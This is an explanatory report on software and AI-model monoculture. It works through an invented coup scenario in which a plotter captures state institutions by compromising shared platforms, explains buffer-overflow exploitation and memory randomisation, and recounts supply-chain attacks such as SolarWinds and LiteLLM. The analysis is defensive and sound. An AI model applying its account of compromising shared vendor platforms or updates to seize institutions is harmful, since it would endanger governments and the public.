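# Software monoculture, vendor diversity and the compromise of many institutions at once

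## Shared software and the institutions that depend on it

A software monoculture is a group of institutions that all depend on the same platform, meaning the software product, cloud service or AI model on which they run their work. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every field is planted with the same variety. Similarly, an attack that works on one copy of a product will usually work on the others, so institutions with little else in common can be compromised at the same time. A 2003 report on Microsoft brought wide attention to this argument, which now also applies to AI models.

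Critics of monoculture usually propose vendor diversity as the remedy. This means spreading institutions, or functions within one, over platforms from different vendors. A vendor is the company or project that supplies a platform and can change, update or withdraw it. Rulers who feared coups have long kept rival armed forces for a similar reason, so that no plotter could capture them all. The comparison holds only to the extent that different vendors' platforms fail separately. Diversity also costs money, requires more skill and makes working together harder.

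### Flaws, fixes and the people who hold the keys

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method for using that flaw, often a short program. A vulnerability can go unnoticed for years and do no harm. Once somebody has written an exploit, however, using it against another institution that runs the same flawed version takes almost no extra work, and an attacker can try it on thousands of targets over the internet in an hour.

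Vendors repair vulnerabilities by issuing patches, which are corrections to the program's code. Attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack institutions that have not yet installed the patch. Many vendors therefore use automatic updates, in which customers' machines fetch and install new code without anyone at the institution examining it first. Automatic updates fix flaws quickly, but they also let the vendor run new code on every customer's machines at any time, and anyone who takes over the vendor's update system can do the same.

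An administrator account lets its user install software, create and delete other users, and read or alter nearly everything on a system. Attackers who get in as ordinary users generally try to obtain one. In a cloud service, the software runs on the vendor's computers and customers reach it over a network. Each customer has administrators who manage its own staff's accounts, and the vendor has administrators who maintain the machines that all the customers share. A dishonest employee at the vendor may be able to compromise customers without exploiting a vulnerability.

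These facts together explain how one attack, or one act by an insider at a vendor, can give control over several institutions at once, which this report calls a common-mode compromise. An outsider can cause one by reusing an exploit, and either an outsider or an insider can cause one through the vendor's updates or administrator accounts. Prompt patching helps against a reused exploit, but it does not help against a corrupted update and can make matters worse, because the customers who patch fastest install the bad code first.

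### AI models, rented and downloaded

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on very broad data, that other people adapt to many different jobs. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model may sit behind a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool for searching case files, so a buyer may be looking at two products with different names and screens that rest on the same model. Something two vendors both rely on is an upstream dependency.

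A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that store what it learned in training and determine how it responds. An institution can use those weights in two ways.

In the first arrangement, the institution sends a request to the vendor's servers, which run the model and return the answer. The weights never leave the vendor. If researchers find a fault, the vendor can correct it for every customer in an afternoon. It can also change the model's behaviour, or stop serving the model, just as fast.

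Alternatively, where the developer allows it, an institution can download the model's weights and run the model on hardware it controls. Nobody can then switch the model off remotely, and a break-in at the developer after the download does not affect the copy. But the institution must find the machines and the staff, and must replace a faulty model itself. Attackers can also download the same file and practise attacks on it for as long as they like. Downloading therefore makes institutions less dependent on the vendor but does not end the monoculture, because a hundred ministries that each run the same file on their own hardware still share any flaws it contains.

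### Compromise, outage and withdrawal

Dependence on a vendor carries at least three different risks, though people often speak of them as a single risk. A precaution against one may be useless against another.

In a compromise, an attacker gains control of the platform. It may keep working normally, which is part of the danger because staff have no reason to stop using it. In an outage, the platform stops working because of something like a bad update, a fire or a cut cable, possibly without benefiting anyone. In a withdrawal, a vendor or government deliberately cuts off access to a platform that still works. These events can overlap. For example, criminals who encrypt a hospital's files for ransom use a compromise to cause an outage.

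Withdrawal used to be the least familiar of the three, but two large cases occurred in 2026, both involving Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June the US government, citing national security, told the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* recounts that the company switched both models off for everyone late on 12 June rather than try to sort users by nationality across a shared cloud service. American customers, whom the order did not target, also lost access, although no one had broken in and no machine had failed.

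In a report of 7 July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, as quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee cited as evidence the restrictions on Anthropic and later limits affecting OpenAI's newest models.

In the other case, the customer ended the relationship. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep the US military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use them for all lawful purposes. Early in 2026 it designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled against the designation in late August, though a second case was still before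 an appeals court in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported an estimate from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors by 10 September. More than six months after the order, one of the best-funded customers in the world had still not finished leaving. This is a mild case of lock-in, the state in which leaving a vendor costs so much that a customer stays despite better alternatives.

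Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". He feared that the model might fall behind its competitors and leave soldiers with inferior tools, not that an attacker might take control of it. A second vendor on standby is a good safeguard against falling behind, outages and withdrawals, because it only has to work when the first one does not. But a second platform connected to the same files and staff may give an attacker another way in.

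### How many institutions share a vendor

The US military is a recent example of how fast a shared AI platform can spread. On 9 December 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial AI models. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it, and the War Department (2025) promised that others would follow for all military personnel, civilians and contractors. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a message from Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, telling the workforce to log in at once and use AI every day.

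GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. For almost nine months, Gemini was the only big commercial model on the site. On 31 August 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) attributes Claude's absence to the dispute with Anthropic. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the site, out of a workforce of just over 3 million, and the department presented the addition of Grok as a step towards "eliminating vendor lock". In September an official said more than 2 million people had used the site in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

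The Pentagon's move from one vendor to three on its unclassified portal is nominal vendor diversity, because the same people have access to all three models. Lopez describes the benefit as the chance to get "a first, second and third opinion", which does help a clerk checking a summary. The arrangement does not put the army on one vendor and the navy on another. All users also still reach the models through a single website, so whoever controlled that site might be able to interfere with every user's access to all three.

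Civilian government in Britain has become similarly concentrated, with much less publicity. Its systems are built on hyperscale cloud, which is computing rented from the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale, mainly American ones such as Amazon and Microsoft. About 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on it in 2023/24. The share rises to 99%, across more than 1,100 organisations, when other software that runs on those clouds is included. The Next Web (2026) took these figures from an analysis by the trade publication Computer Weekly. Of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to the cloud companies or their resellers.

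These figures measure spending, so a council that rents a little storage for old photographs counts the same as a ministry that could not operate without the cloud. The percentages also don't show that everyone depends on one company, since several compete. They do show that almost every public body in the country buys cloud services from at least one of these companies.

Besides cloud services, departments are now choosing AI tools, and some are choosing the same one. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament on 8 June 2026 that her department had cleared only one generative AI tool (software that produces text, images or code on request), Microsoft Copilot (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The next day, the business department listed Copilot and DBT Assist among its tools (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*,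 2026). The Scottish Government gives all its staff Copilot Chat and prefers it for general purposes (Scottish Government, *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector*).

Three administrations are too few to prove a statewide trend, but they show how a monoculture can form without anybody deciding on one. A security team that must vet each tool has good reason to approve a single product from a company whose software the staff already use. When several teams separately reason that way, their institutions end up on the same platform.

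### Five bodies and a plotter

The example from here on is an invented state with five institutions: the army, the national police, the interior ministry, the courts and the central bank. A plotter who wants to seize the state must control any three of them. Three is therefore the capture threshold, the number of institutions an attacker must control to reach the goal. The plotter might be a foreign intelligence service, an ambitious minister or a vendor's employee.

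The example makes three important simplifications. It gives the five bodies equal weight, although in most real coups the army would matter more than the central bank. It assumes that whoever controls a body's platform controls the body, which is plausible for a system that transmits orders or pays salaries but much less so for a chatbot that edits memos. It also assumes that the plotter can act before anyone notices and goes back to telephones and paper.

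Within those limits, the way the state distributes its bodies over platforms fixes how many platforms the plotter has to compromise.

| Distribution of the five bodies | Fewest platforms the plotter must compromise |
|---|---|
| All five on one platform | 1 |
| Two platforms, split 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Three platforms, split 2, 2 and 1 | 2 |
| Four platforms, split 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Five platforms, one body each | 3 |
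| All five bodies relying on each of three platforms | 1 |

Adding a second vendor does not raise the minimum number of platforms a plotter must break. However the state divides five bodies between two platforms, one platform serves at least three of them, and breaking that one is enough. A third vendor raises the minimum to two, provided no platform serves more than two bodies; with a split of 3, 1 and 1, the minimum is still one. With a split of 2, 2 and 1, breaking any two platforms is enough. A fourth vendor keeps the minimum at two but narrows the plotter's choice. The split is then 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the pair must include the platform that serves two bodies, and a plotter who cannot break that one must break all three of the others.

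The last row resembles an extreme version of the arrangement on GenAI.mil. If all five bodies rely on all three models for important work, the plotter can pick the weakest model and reach every body through it. Three vendors then protect the state no better than one, and arguably worse, because the plotter has three chances to find a weak model.

If a platform that serves all five bodies fails or its vendor withdraws it, the plotter does not gain control of any of them, so the loss does not count towards the three the plotter needs. It might still help a plotter who already commands loyal troops, because police who cannot communicate and courts that cannot issue orders are slow to resist.

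The table counts platforms, which may not match the number of separate attacks the plotter needs. Five products from five vendors require three separate attacks only if they are independent, meaning that breaking into one makes breaking into another no more likely. If the products share a code library or run on the same cloud, for example, one attack may compromise three of them, and the plotter then faces the task in the table's first row.

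## The argument against software monoculture and the replies to it

The best-known case for vendor diversity is a report that seven computer security specialists published on 24 September 2003. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues wrote about Microsoft Windows, soon after the worms Nimda and Slammer had spread through Windows machines around the world. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next over a network, so that each victim becomes an attacker. Their argument has four steps:

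1. Copies of the same software have the same flaws.
2. An attack that travels over a network can reach every copy.
3. Spare copies protect against random faults, such as a failed disk, but not against a flaw that all the copies share.
4. Therefore only different products can limit the damage from such an attack.

The third step of the argument departs from ordinary engineering advice about backups. A hospital keeps a generator because whatever cuts the mains supply rarely stops the generator as well. Similarly, a second Windows server is a good backup if the first one's disk fails. But a worm that has infected the first server through a flaw in Windows can infect the second through the same flaw a moment later.

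Geer and colleagues recognised that an attack on a single system, such as the one that handles emergency calls, can also harm a whole society. But a government knows which systems those are and can spend heavily on guarding them. Worms spread most easily among ordinary users, who had the least skill and were adding computers fastest. The Slammer worm used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. By mid-September 2003 the company had issued 39 patches that year, about one every six days, and few users could keep up.

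### Market share, lock-in and the 50% rule

The authors cited two market researchers as evidence of a monoculture. IDC put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com put Windows' market share above 97%. These figures fit desktop computers better than servers. Geer (2004) remarked in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* that machine rooms were more diverse than desktops. Neither figure measures Windows' share within a government or an industry such as electricity, where the authors wanted to set a limit.

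They blamed the concentration on lock-in, which they said Microsoft had engineered by joining its applications to Windows through interfaces too complex and poorly documented for competitors to use. Customers' documents then tied them to Office, Office tied them to Windows, and exchanging Office files with colleagues discouraged them from leaving. They argued that none of this was technically necessary, citing Apple's Safari browser, which was built around a generic library that was easy to replace.

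*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* also argued that this tight integration made Windows less secure. It estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones. It then inferred that they had 15 to 35 times as many flaws, using a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Nobody had counted the flaws, but the case against monoculture does not depend on the figure. Geer said in an interview quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

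Their most concrete proposal was that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in use in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted to require products to work together through open standards. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since that would leave two monopolies. They preferred to make Microsoft publish its interfaces, or offer Office on Linux and the Mac with equal features.

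Geer and colleagues asserted that the 50% limit would remove the monoculture risk, but they did not derive the figure or test it numerically. In the invented state with five equal bodies, no platform could serve more than two of them under the limit. The state would need at least three vendors, and the plotter would have to break two platforms instead of one. In a real government, though, the limit would apply to the share of computers rather than of institutions. If schools and hospitals own most of the machines, the army, the police and the interior ministry could all run one operating system within the limit, and a plotter who broke it would still control all three.

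### The publisher and the dismissal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade group, published the report. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) noted that the CCIA's members included Sun and Oracle, direct competitors of Microsoft, and that it had supported the American and European antitrust investigations of the company. The CCIA also wrote an introduction accusing Microsoft of designing its software to shut out competitors illegally. Geer said that the seven authors had acted on their own initiative and without funding. The CCIA's president said the association had no role in the content.

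Geer was then chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that earned much of its income from Microsoft. @stake dismissed him the day after the report came out. A company official told Computerworld that the reason was respect for clients, not the report's content. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, quotes a spokeswoman denying that Microsoft had applied any pressure. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the report who sat on @stake's advisory board, told Fisher that there had been a lot of pressure, though perhaps not overt.

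In November 2004 Microsoft announced that it would join the CCIA, compensate it for some legal costs and give it substantial support, while the CCIA dropped its antitrust challenges to the company (Microsoft, 2004).

The report's account of Microsoft's motives suited the members of its publisher, the CCIA, which is a good reason to treat that account with care. The publisher's interest matters much less for the four steps, which readers can check for themselves. Some critics had interests too. Microsoft was a founding member of Americans for Technology Leadership, which called the report a "shameless" campaign.

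### Whether the copies are really the same

Within months, Dave Aucsmith, a security specialist at Microsoft, questioned the first step of the argument in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice* (2003). That step held that networks run "essentially the same software", a phrase that can cover many versions and configurations. Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, made a similar point about his own computer, which combined Windows with particular settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software that no two machines were likely to share in full.

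Schneier later accepted part of this objection. In his 2010 essay *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he observed that the virulent Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1%. Some machines had up-to-date antivirus software, and others were on locked-down networks.

Geer replied to Ranum in 2004 that a monoculture "does not imply identicality". He argued that machines form a monoculture once enough of them share a vulnerability, even if they differ in other ways. He added that a worm may enter different machines through different flaws and leave the same back door in each, which makes the machines more alike.

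Geer's reply preserves the first step of the argument but makes it harder to test, because he also said that people may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. Ranum's objection is strongest when the attack is a worm, which has to work unattended on machines its writer has never seen. An attacker targeting five chosen institutions can study each one's settings and adjust the exploit, so small differences between them would probably do little more than delay the attack.

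### How far an attack can travel

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004 and cited the Slammer worm against his argument. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports Charney's point that Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still measurably affected the network. Charney argued that if so few machines could have that effect, the world would need millions of different operating systems, not just two.

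This is a strong objection to diversity as a cure for congestion. Slammer's traffic slowed the network for everyone, whatever software they ran, but it did not give anyone control of the bystanders' machines. An attacker can use a flaw to take over only the machines that run the flawed software, so running a different product does protect against takeover.

In *Cyber Security* (2004), Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepted that attacks spread and proposed disconnecting the most important machines. Picker, whose research Microsoft supported through a university programme, compared ten connected computers running different operating systems with ten isolated computers all running Windows. Isolating the Windows machines costs next to nothing, while creating new operating systems and all their applications would be extraordinarily expensive.

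Isolation makes sense for the controls of a power station. Picker granted that it would be useless for Amazon, whose customers can reach it only over the public network. Isolation is also impossible for an institution that rents a cloud service or an AI model, though one that downloads a model's weights could isolate its copy.

### What identical copies can still do

Critics have mostly not challenged the third step, but identical copies may be more useful to defenders than it suggests. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of one application should watch for attacks together and notify one another. A warning from one copy helps the others because the same attack would work on them. One copy must detect the attack before it has reached them all, so the scheme would help less against an attacker who strikes every target at once.

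Picker also warned against treating diversity as a backup. If Chicago's law school used only Windows and Yale's used only Macintoshes, a Windows virus would stop work at Chicago, and Yale could not write Chicago's papers. Likewise, courts that are still running cannot do the central bank's job. Giving the five bodies different platforms may stop a plotter from capturing three of them, but each body still needs its own backup.

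### Whether different products limit the damage

Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. In *Monoculture*, a short exchange, Geer and Aucsmith (2003) disagreed about whether diversity was worth having. Geer called platform diversity "the only answer". Aucsmith replied that it would raise the cost of buying, running and maintaining computers, and that institutions with custom applications would have to develop them for each platform. He wrote that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He added that living things, for all their variety, share basic chemistry such as the Krebs cycle, by which cells release energy from food.

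Geer conceded the point about cost in the 2004 debate. He answered the chemistry argument by saying that the few components common to all life are also the best defended, and that nature has reduced them to their essentials. He and his co-authors had described Windows as the opposite. The airline comparison works for a single company, which bears most of the loss if its fleet cannot fly. It works less well for a country in which every airline has bought the same aircraft, since no airline considers the others' stranded passengers when it chooses its aircraft.

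A month before the 2003 report, the security researcher Crispin Cowan had raised a different problem. Attackers do not behave like the random faults that engineers expect when they build backups. If two machines each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the faults are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, estimated that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort needed for one, and that the defender's effort doubles too.

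Doubling the work may not matter much to a rich intelligence service, but it matters a great deal to a dishonest employee at a vendor. That employee can easily reach every customer of one company but has no administrator account at the other, so the second platform may be out of reach. Cowan's estimate therefore fits outsiders who look for flaws better than it fits insiders.

Schneier gave three further reasons for doubt in 2010. One is that administrators who look after two operating systems usually know each of them less well. He thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less skilled people.

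He also thought that two or three products provide very little diversity. Traditional South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might run two operating systems or buy its routers from three vendors. He is right about two platforms for the five bodies, but three are an improvement if none serves more than two bodies. Having a few products helps more when the aim is to keep an attacker below a capture threshold than when it is to stop a worm.

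Schneier's last point is that a network is about as secure as its weakest part, so a diverse network gives attackers more chances. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, made a similar argument after the 2003 report. He said that an institution with several operating systems takes on the flaws of all of them, and that Linux or other open-source products had appeared in 16 of the previous year's 29 security advisories from the Computer Emergency Response Team.

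A rough calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose each platform independently has a 10% chance of falling to an attacker in a given year. If all five bodies share one platform, the plotter has a 10% chance of capturing all of them. If each has its own, the chance that at least one falls rises to about 41%, but the chance that three or more fall drops to less than 1%. However, if the bodies accept one another's logins without further checks, the first breach may open the rest, and the plotter's chance of capturing them all is then closer to 41%.

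Different products also have to follow the same standards to communicate. Chris Wysopal, @stake's research director, remarked in 2003 that problems in TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, affect every computer on it, yet nobody had removed those protocols. Geer denied that a protocol is a monoculture in itself, because separately written programs can follow the same rules. He said attacks on SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, happened because nearly everyone relied on one compiler, a tool that turned a specification into program code. This is a reasonable defence of protocols, but it also weakens the fourth step, because products from many vendors got the same flaw from that compiler.

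### Birman and Schneider on how attackers react

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, proposed the most developed alternative to vendor diversity. (Fred Schneider is not Bruce Schneier.) *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) argued that the usual warning about monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". It recommended a monoculture combined with automated diversity, which means automatically altering each copy of a product so that an attack built for one copy fails on others.

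Their reasoning grew out of an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to have all new desktop computers run virtually the same versions of the same software. The workshop's findings appear in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). Their argument divides attacks into three classes according to who introduced the weakness.

| Class of attack | Who introduces the weakness | With one standard platform | With several platforms |
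|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | The administrator or user who sets up the machine | Experts can prepare one safe setup for everyone | Some machine is likely to have a bad setup |
| Technology attack | The maker of the software | One exploit can work on every machine | One exploit works on only some machines |
| Trust attack | The designer of the network | The network still needs a separate defence | The attacker can enter through any weak machine and move on |

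A configuration attack might use a factory-set password that nobody changed. A technology attack uses a programming or design error, such as the Windows flaws that worms exploited. In a trust attack, the intruder takes over one machine and exploits its neighbours' trust in what it sends them.

Birman and Schneider then considered how attackers would respond to each improvement in defence. Attackers have no reason to spend months on a subtle exploit while simple configuration mistakes still let them in. Participants in the workshop believed that such mistakes were the most common way in, so they recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture and have experts lock down a single configuration.

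Once that route closes, attackers turn to flaws in the software itself, and the monoculture makes this worse because every machine has the same flaws. The defender therefore adds automated diversity next, which makes copied exploits unreliable but leaves the product looking the same to its users and maintainers. The workshop advised the Air Force to move quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, which randomised the memory layout of the operating system.

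Buying from several vendors would not stop attacks that exploit trust between machines. It could make them easier, because an intruder could choose among machines with different flaws and use the first one compromised to reach the others. The workshop recommended countering these attacks by redesigning the network so that machines trust each other less and each program has only the permissions it needs.

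The order of these moves assumes that configuration attacks are common, but Schneider acknowledged that the workshop had no data on this. Its participants thought the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, probably did. The advice was also meant for one organisation with a single chain of command. If the army, the police and the courts adopted one configuration under one team of experts, that team would hold administrator accounts in all three. An air force might accept this, but a state that fears an internal plot has more reason to object.

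### How randomised memory stops a copied exploit

The form of automated diversity in Vista defends against an attack called a buffer overflow. A program keeps its data and its instructions in the computer's memory, where every position has a numbered address. When the program starts a subtask, it stores a return address, which tells the processor where to continue afterwards. On an unprotected machine the attack goes as follows:

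1. The program sets aside space for a piece of input, such as 64 characters for a name, close to a return address.
2. Because of a programming error, it does not check the length of what arrives. The attacker sends 80 characters, and the extra ones overwrite the return address.
3. The attacker has chosen those characters so that the new address points to instructions useful for taking over the machine.
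4. When the subtask ends, the processor jumps to that address and carries out the instructions.

To build the exploit, the attacker must know where the useful instructions are in memory. If every copy of the program arranges its memory in the same way, the attacker can find the address once on their own machine and reuse it everywhere. With randomisation, the operating system puts the parts of the program in different places on different machines. Instructions at address 5,000 on the attacker's machine might be at 83,000 on the victim's. The overflow still happens, but the processor jumps to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes within a few instructions.

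The Morris worm had shown the same effect by accident in 1988, when it spread across the early internet. Bain, Faatz and colleagues report in *Diversity as a Defense Strategy in Information Systems* that one of its methods was a buffer overflow that worked on VAX computers running 4.3BSD, a version of Unix. On Sun's version of Unix, the same overflow only caused a crash because the return address was in a slightly different position. The worm could still infect Sun machines by guessing passwords or abusing logins that machines accepted from one another on trust, since neither method depended on the layout of memory.

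Randomisation leaves the flaw in place, so an exploit can still succeed by chance. If there are 256 possible layouts, an attacker who tries one address on 1,000 machines can expect to compromise about four of them and crash most of the rest. If a crashed program restarts with the same layout, the attacker can keep guessing and will succeed within 256 attempts. Attackers may also learn the layout without guessing: *N-Variant Systems*, a paper on a related defence, notes that the secret can leak or come from an insider, and that remote attacks had already beaten memory randomisation. Even a successful defence turns a compromise into an outage, which Schneider's workshop considered a serious drawback for military command systems.

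Geer told eWeek that he saw Microsoft's adoption of the technique as "total vindication" (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Microsoft's decision supports the first three steps of the argument, since randomising copies is only useful if identical copies are dangerous. But it counts against the fourth, at least for buffer overflows, because it showed that a single vendor could make its copies differ without anyone buying another product.

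Other kinds of attack do not depend on memory addresses. Someone with a stolen password logs in as the owner would, and the login program works normally wherever it sits in memory. If an administrator has left a folder of secret files open to the public, an attacker can read them on any machine with that setting. The LoveLetter worm of 2000 was a script, a list of commands that Windows carried out when someone opened an email attachment, so its author never needed to know a memory address.

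Windows Vista's randomisation of memory addresses would not stop a malicious update issued by a vendor's employee. The operating system treats the update as ordinary software from the vendor, so it loads the code at random addresses and adjusts its internal references to match, as it does for a genuine update. The code then runs correctly on every customer's machine. An expertly locked-down configuration would not stop the update either, but institutions that use another vendor's product would not receive it.

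## How one failure reaches many institutions at once

Since 2003, single events have spread through shared software by at least five routes. These events differed in whether they gave an attacker control or only interrupted a service, and in how much a second vendor would have helped.

| Route | Case | What the victims shared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | Slammer worm, 2003 | Microsoft's database software | The worm took over machines, but nobody directed them; the harm was loss of service |
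| Malicious update | SolarWinds, 2020 | Network monitoring software | Attacker control |
| Malicious update | LiteLLM, 2026 | A code library for reaching AI models | Attackers stole credentials and tried to use them |
| Stolen master credential | Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | A vendor's login system | Attacker control of email accounts |
| Faulty update | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software | Loss of service only |
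| Withdrawal | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two AI models | Loss of service only |

### A shared flaw: the Slammer worm

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, and in a smaller version of the same product. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet. An infected machine picked internet addresses at random and sent a copy to each without waiting for a reply, so only its connection speed limited how fast it could send them.

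The Slammer worm infected at least about 75,000 machines, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). It reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double.

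Nobody counted the institutions those 75,000 machines belonged to, but Slammer disrupted some important ones. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. The sheer volume of traffic caused most of this damage. Slammer contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and its author had no way to control it after its release.

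The worm's author chose that restraint. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a subtler worm could stop sending copies once it had infected everything and lie dormant on more than 75,000 machines. If such a worm spread for only ten minutes, defenders would probably need hours or days to identify the attack and might never find many of the infected machines.

A second database vendor would have reduced the number of victims but would hardly have slowed the worm. While a random-scanning worm is still rare, its doubling time is roughly

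0.69 × A ÷ (s × N)

where A is the number of possible addresses, s is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, and N is the number of vulnerable machines. The internet then had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. If half of those machines had run a different product without the flaw, the doubling time would have been about 20 seconds. Leaving out the congestion that slowed the real worm, it would have reached nearly all the remaining machines in about five minutes instead of under three. System administrators took up to an hour to start blocking the traffic, so two extra minutes would not have helped them.

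The other half of the machines would still have escaped infection, which is a benefit if they belong to the courts or the police. But a small market share is poor protection on its own. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. Attackers had previously thought populations that small were hardly worth scanning for.

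### A malicious update: SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. Attackers got into the company and used its own updates to break into its customers. The United States and other governments have attributed the attack to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, as SecurityWeek reported in 2021. It went as follows:

1. The attackers entered SolarWinds' systems at least nine months before October 2019. The company could not establish exactly when or how.
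2. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code into Orion while SolarWinds' machines were building it, which means turning the source code that programmers write into a finished product.
3. They then inserted a back door, later named SUNBURST, into the versions of Orion that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020.
4. Customers installed these versions as ordinary updates. SUNBURST tried to contact a server belonging to the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue.

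The attackers never changed the stored source code, so a programmer reading through it would have found nothing wrong.

The figure of 18,000, which press reports often gave as the number of organisations hacked, is an upper limit on the number that received the update. Paganini (2020), in *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, quotes a December 2020 filing in which SolarWinds said it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. Five months later the company put the number hacked at fewer than 100. It explained the gap in *An investigative update of the cyberattack*. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach the attackers. For most of the rest, a sample of internet address lookups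 showed no sign of contact with the attackers' server.

SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, but the US government's count of nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies was of the same order, according to Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021).

The lower figure correctly measures the harm done, but it understates what the attackers could have done, because they chose how many of the connected servers to exploit. Even so, they got into nine agencies of one government, three times the capture threshold in the invented state. Their purpose was espionage, and an intruder who can read an agency's files is still far from able to run the agency. The operation was also slow. About nine months passed between the first malicious release and 13 December 2020, when SolarWinds warned its customers.

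In this case a second vendor would have limited the harm considerably. An agency that used a competitor's monitoring software would not have received SUNBURST, and SolarWinds did not find it in any of its more than 70 other products. The attackers had spent at least 14 months inside the company before the first malicious release. They would have had to do most of that work again to reach agencies on another vendor's software by the same route.

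SolarWinds later applied a form of diversity to its own production. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and checks the results for tampering. An attacker who corrupts one environment has to corrupt the other two in the same way to avoid detection. The checks are much less useful against a dishonest programmer who alters the source code, because all three environments would then build the same bad product.

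### A poisoned AI library: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free code library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one common format. Institutions often adopt it to switch easily between AI vendors. Many of the customers who have tried hardest to avoid relying on a single vendor therefore depend on LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026.

The first attack began when a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. LiteLLM's automated release system installed the corrupted scanner, and the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers install Python code. These versions searched each machine for passwords and keys, including those for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, and sent them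 to the attackers.

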